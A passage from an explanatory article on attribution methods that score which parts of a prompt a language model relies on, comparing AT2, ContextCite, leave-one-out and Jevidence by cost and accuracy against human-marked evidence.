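with one coefficient θ_h per head. To fit the coefficients, the researchers took 2,000 examples, hid random halves of each context from the model's attention 32 times, and recorded the log odds of the response. They then chose the coefficients whose scores best predicted these results. This takes about 64,000 runs, but only once per model. ContextCite takes at least 32 runs for every response, so AT2 recovers its training cost after about 2,000 responses.

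Averaging attention equally over all heads works badly because only a few heads may be useful. Suppose one head out of ten puts 80% of its attention on a relevant word and 10% on the start of the text, while the other nine put none on the word and 50% on the start. The averages are 8% for the word and 46% for the start. With a coefficient of 1 for the first head and 0 for the others, the scores are 80% and 10%. When Phi-3.5-mini answered a question about the lengths of an American football player's field goals, one head attended strongly to the three distances in the article, while two others attended to seemingly unrelated words.

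Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-3.5-mini and a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. AT2 consistently predicted the effects of removals better than average attention and gradient norms did, and about as well as a separate linear model fitted to many removals for each response. The tests covered individual tokens as well as sentences, so they are more relevant to scoring words than AttriBoT's tests. Coefficients fitted on general instructions worked about as well as those fitted on the task itself. Computing the scores took less than half the time of one model run, even when the software had to recompute the attention weights.

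With learned coefficients, attention scores still ignore the particular value vector at each position. When the target is a single next word, the scores are also the same whatever that word is.

Jevidence, published by Cheng and colleagues in November 2026, applies the idea to language models that choose from a list of answers without writing any text. Unlike AT2, it learns from exact leave-one-out drops in the probability of the chosen answer, and it uses attention from several positions near the end of the prompt as well as from the last one. Each head gets one coefficient for the last position and another for the average of the positions before it. Training used 44,747 mostly short questions with 379,405 removable pieces in total, which required roughly 424,000 model runs.

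The test used 3,279 questions from seven datasets in which people had marked the supporting evidence. The table shows how often each method ranked a marked piece first, for two models and for versions fine-tuned to choose answers.

| Method | Gemma 4 31B | Gemma, fine-tuned | Qwen3.6 27B | Qwen, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jevidence | 88.9% | 90.3% | 77.9% | 85.1% |
| ContextCite, 128 runs | 79.2% | 86.4% | 81.2% | 87.1% |
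| Leave-one-out | 62.9% | 78.4% | 73.2% | 80.4% |
| AT2, adapted | 41.5% | 54.9% | 45.3% | 67.3% |
| Raw attention, last four positions | 80.9% | 76.4% | 13.5% | 12.6% |
| Raw attention, last position | 16.6% | 15.6% | 16.2% | 23.5% |
| Random order | 9.9% | 9.9% | 9.9% | 9.9% |

Jevidence added only 2–7% to the time of a model run, while leave-one-out took 33 to 36 times as long as Jevidence on the Gemma models. AT2's results are low partly because it normally averages attention over a written response. These models don't write one, so Cheng and colleagues used only the attention at the last position.

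Where the attention is read mattered more than how the coefficients are trained. In the changes that led from AT2 to Jevidence, training on single removals instead of random halves raised the average over eight models from 56.0% to 63.1%. Reading the attention at the positions before the last one then raised it to 83.5%. Raw attention, without fitted coefficients, is a good guide on Gemma when read at the right positions, but it is close to useless on Qwen.

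The results can also be sensitive to the choice of positions. On financial reports, the fine-tuned Qwen model reached 69.3% when Jevidence averaged over eight earlier positions and 93.5% when it averaged over seven. Jevidence beat leave-one-out on 20 of 24 models, and the four exceptions were all Qwen3 models without fine-tuning.

Jevidence does better than the leave-one-out scores it learned from because the test measures agreement with people rather than the effect of removal. On questions where removing a single marked piece lowered the answer's probability by at least five percentage points, Jevidence led by only 1.2 points on the fine-tuned Gemma model and 4.6 on the original. It led by 20 to 42 points on the other questions, which include those where a low leave-one-out score is correct because the text repeats the evidence or the model can answer without it.

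In another experiment that supports this conclusion, Cheng and colleagues asked models whether a proposed figure correctly answered a question about a financial report. The figure was correct, wrong or replaced with the letter "x". Jevidence found the marked evidence about equally often in all three cases, while leave-one-out did much worse when the figure was wrong or an "x". A method that finds the same evidence for any proposed answer is useful for checking answers, but it probably measures the evidence's relevance to the question more than its effect on the model's decision.
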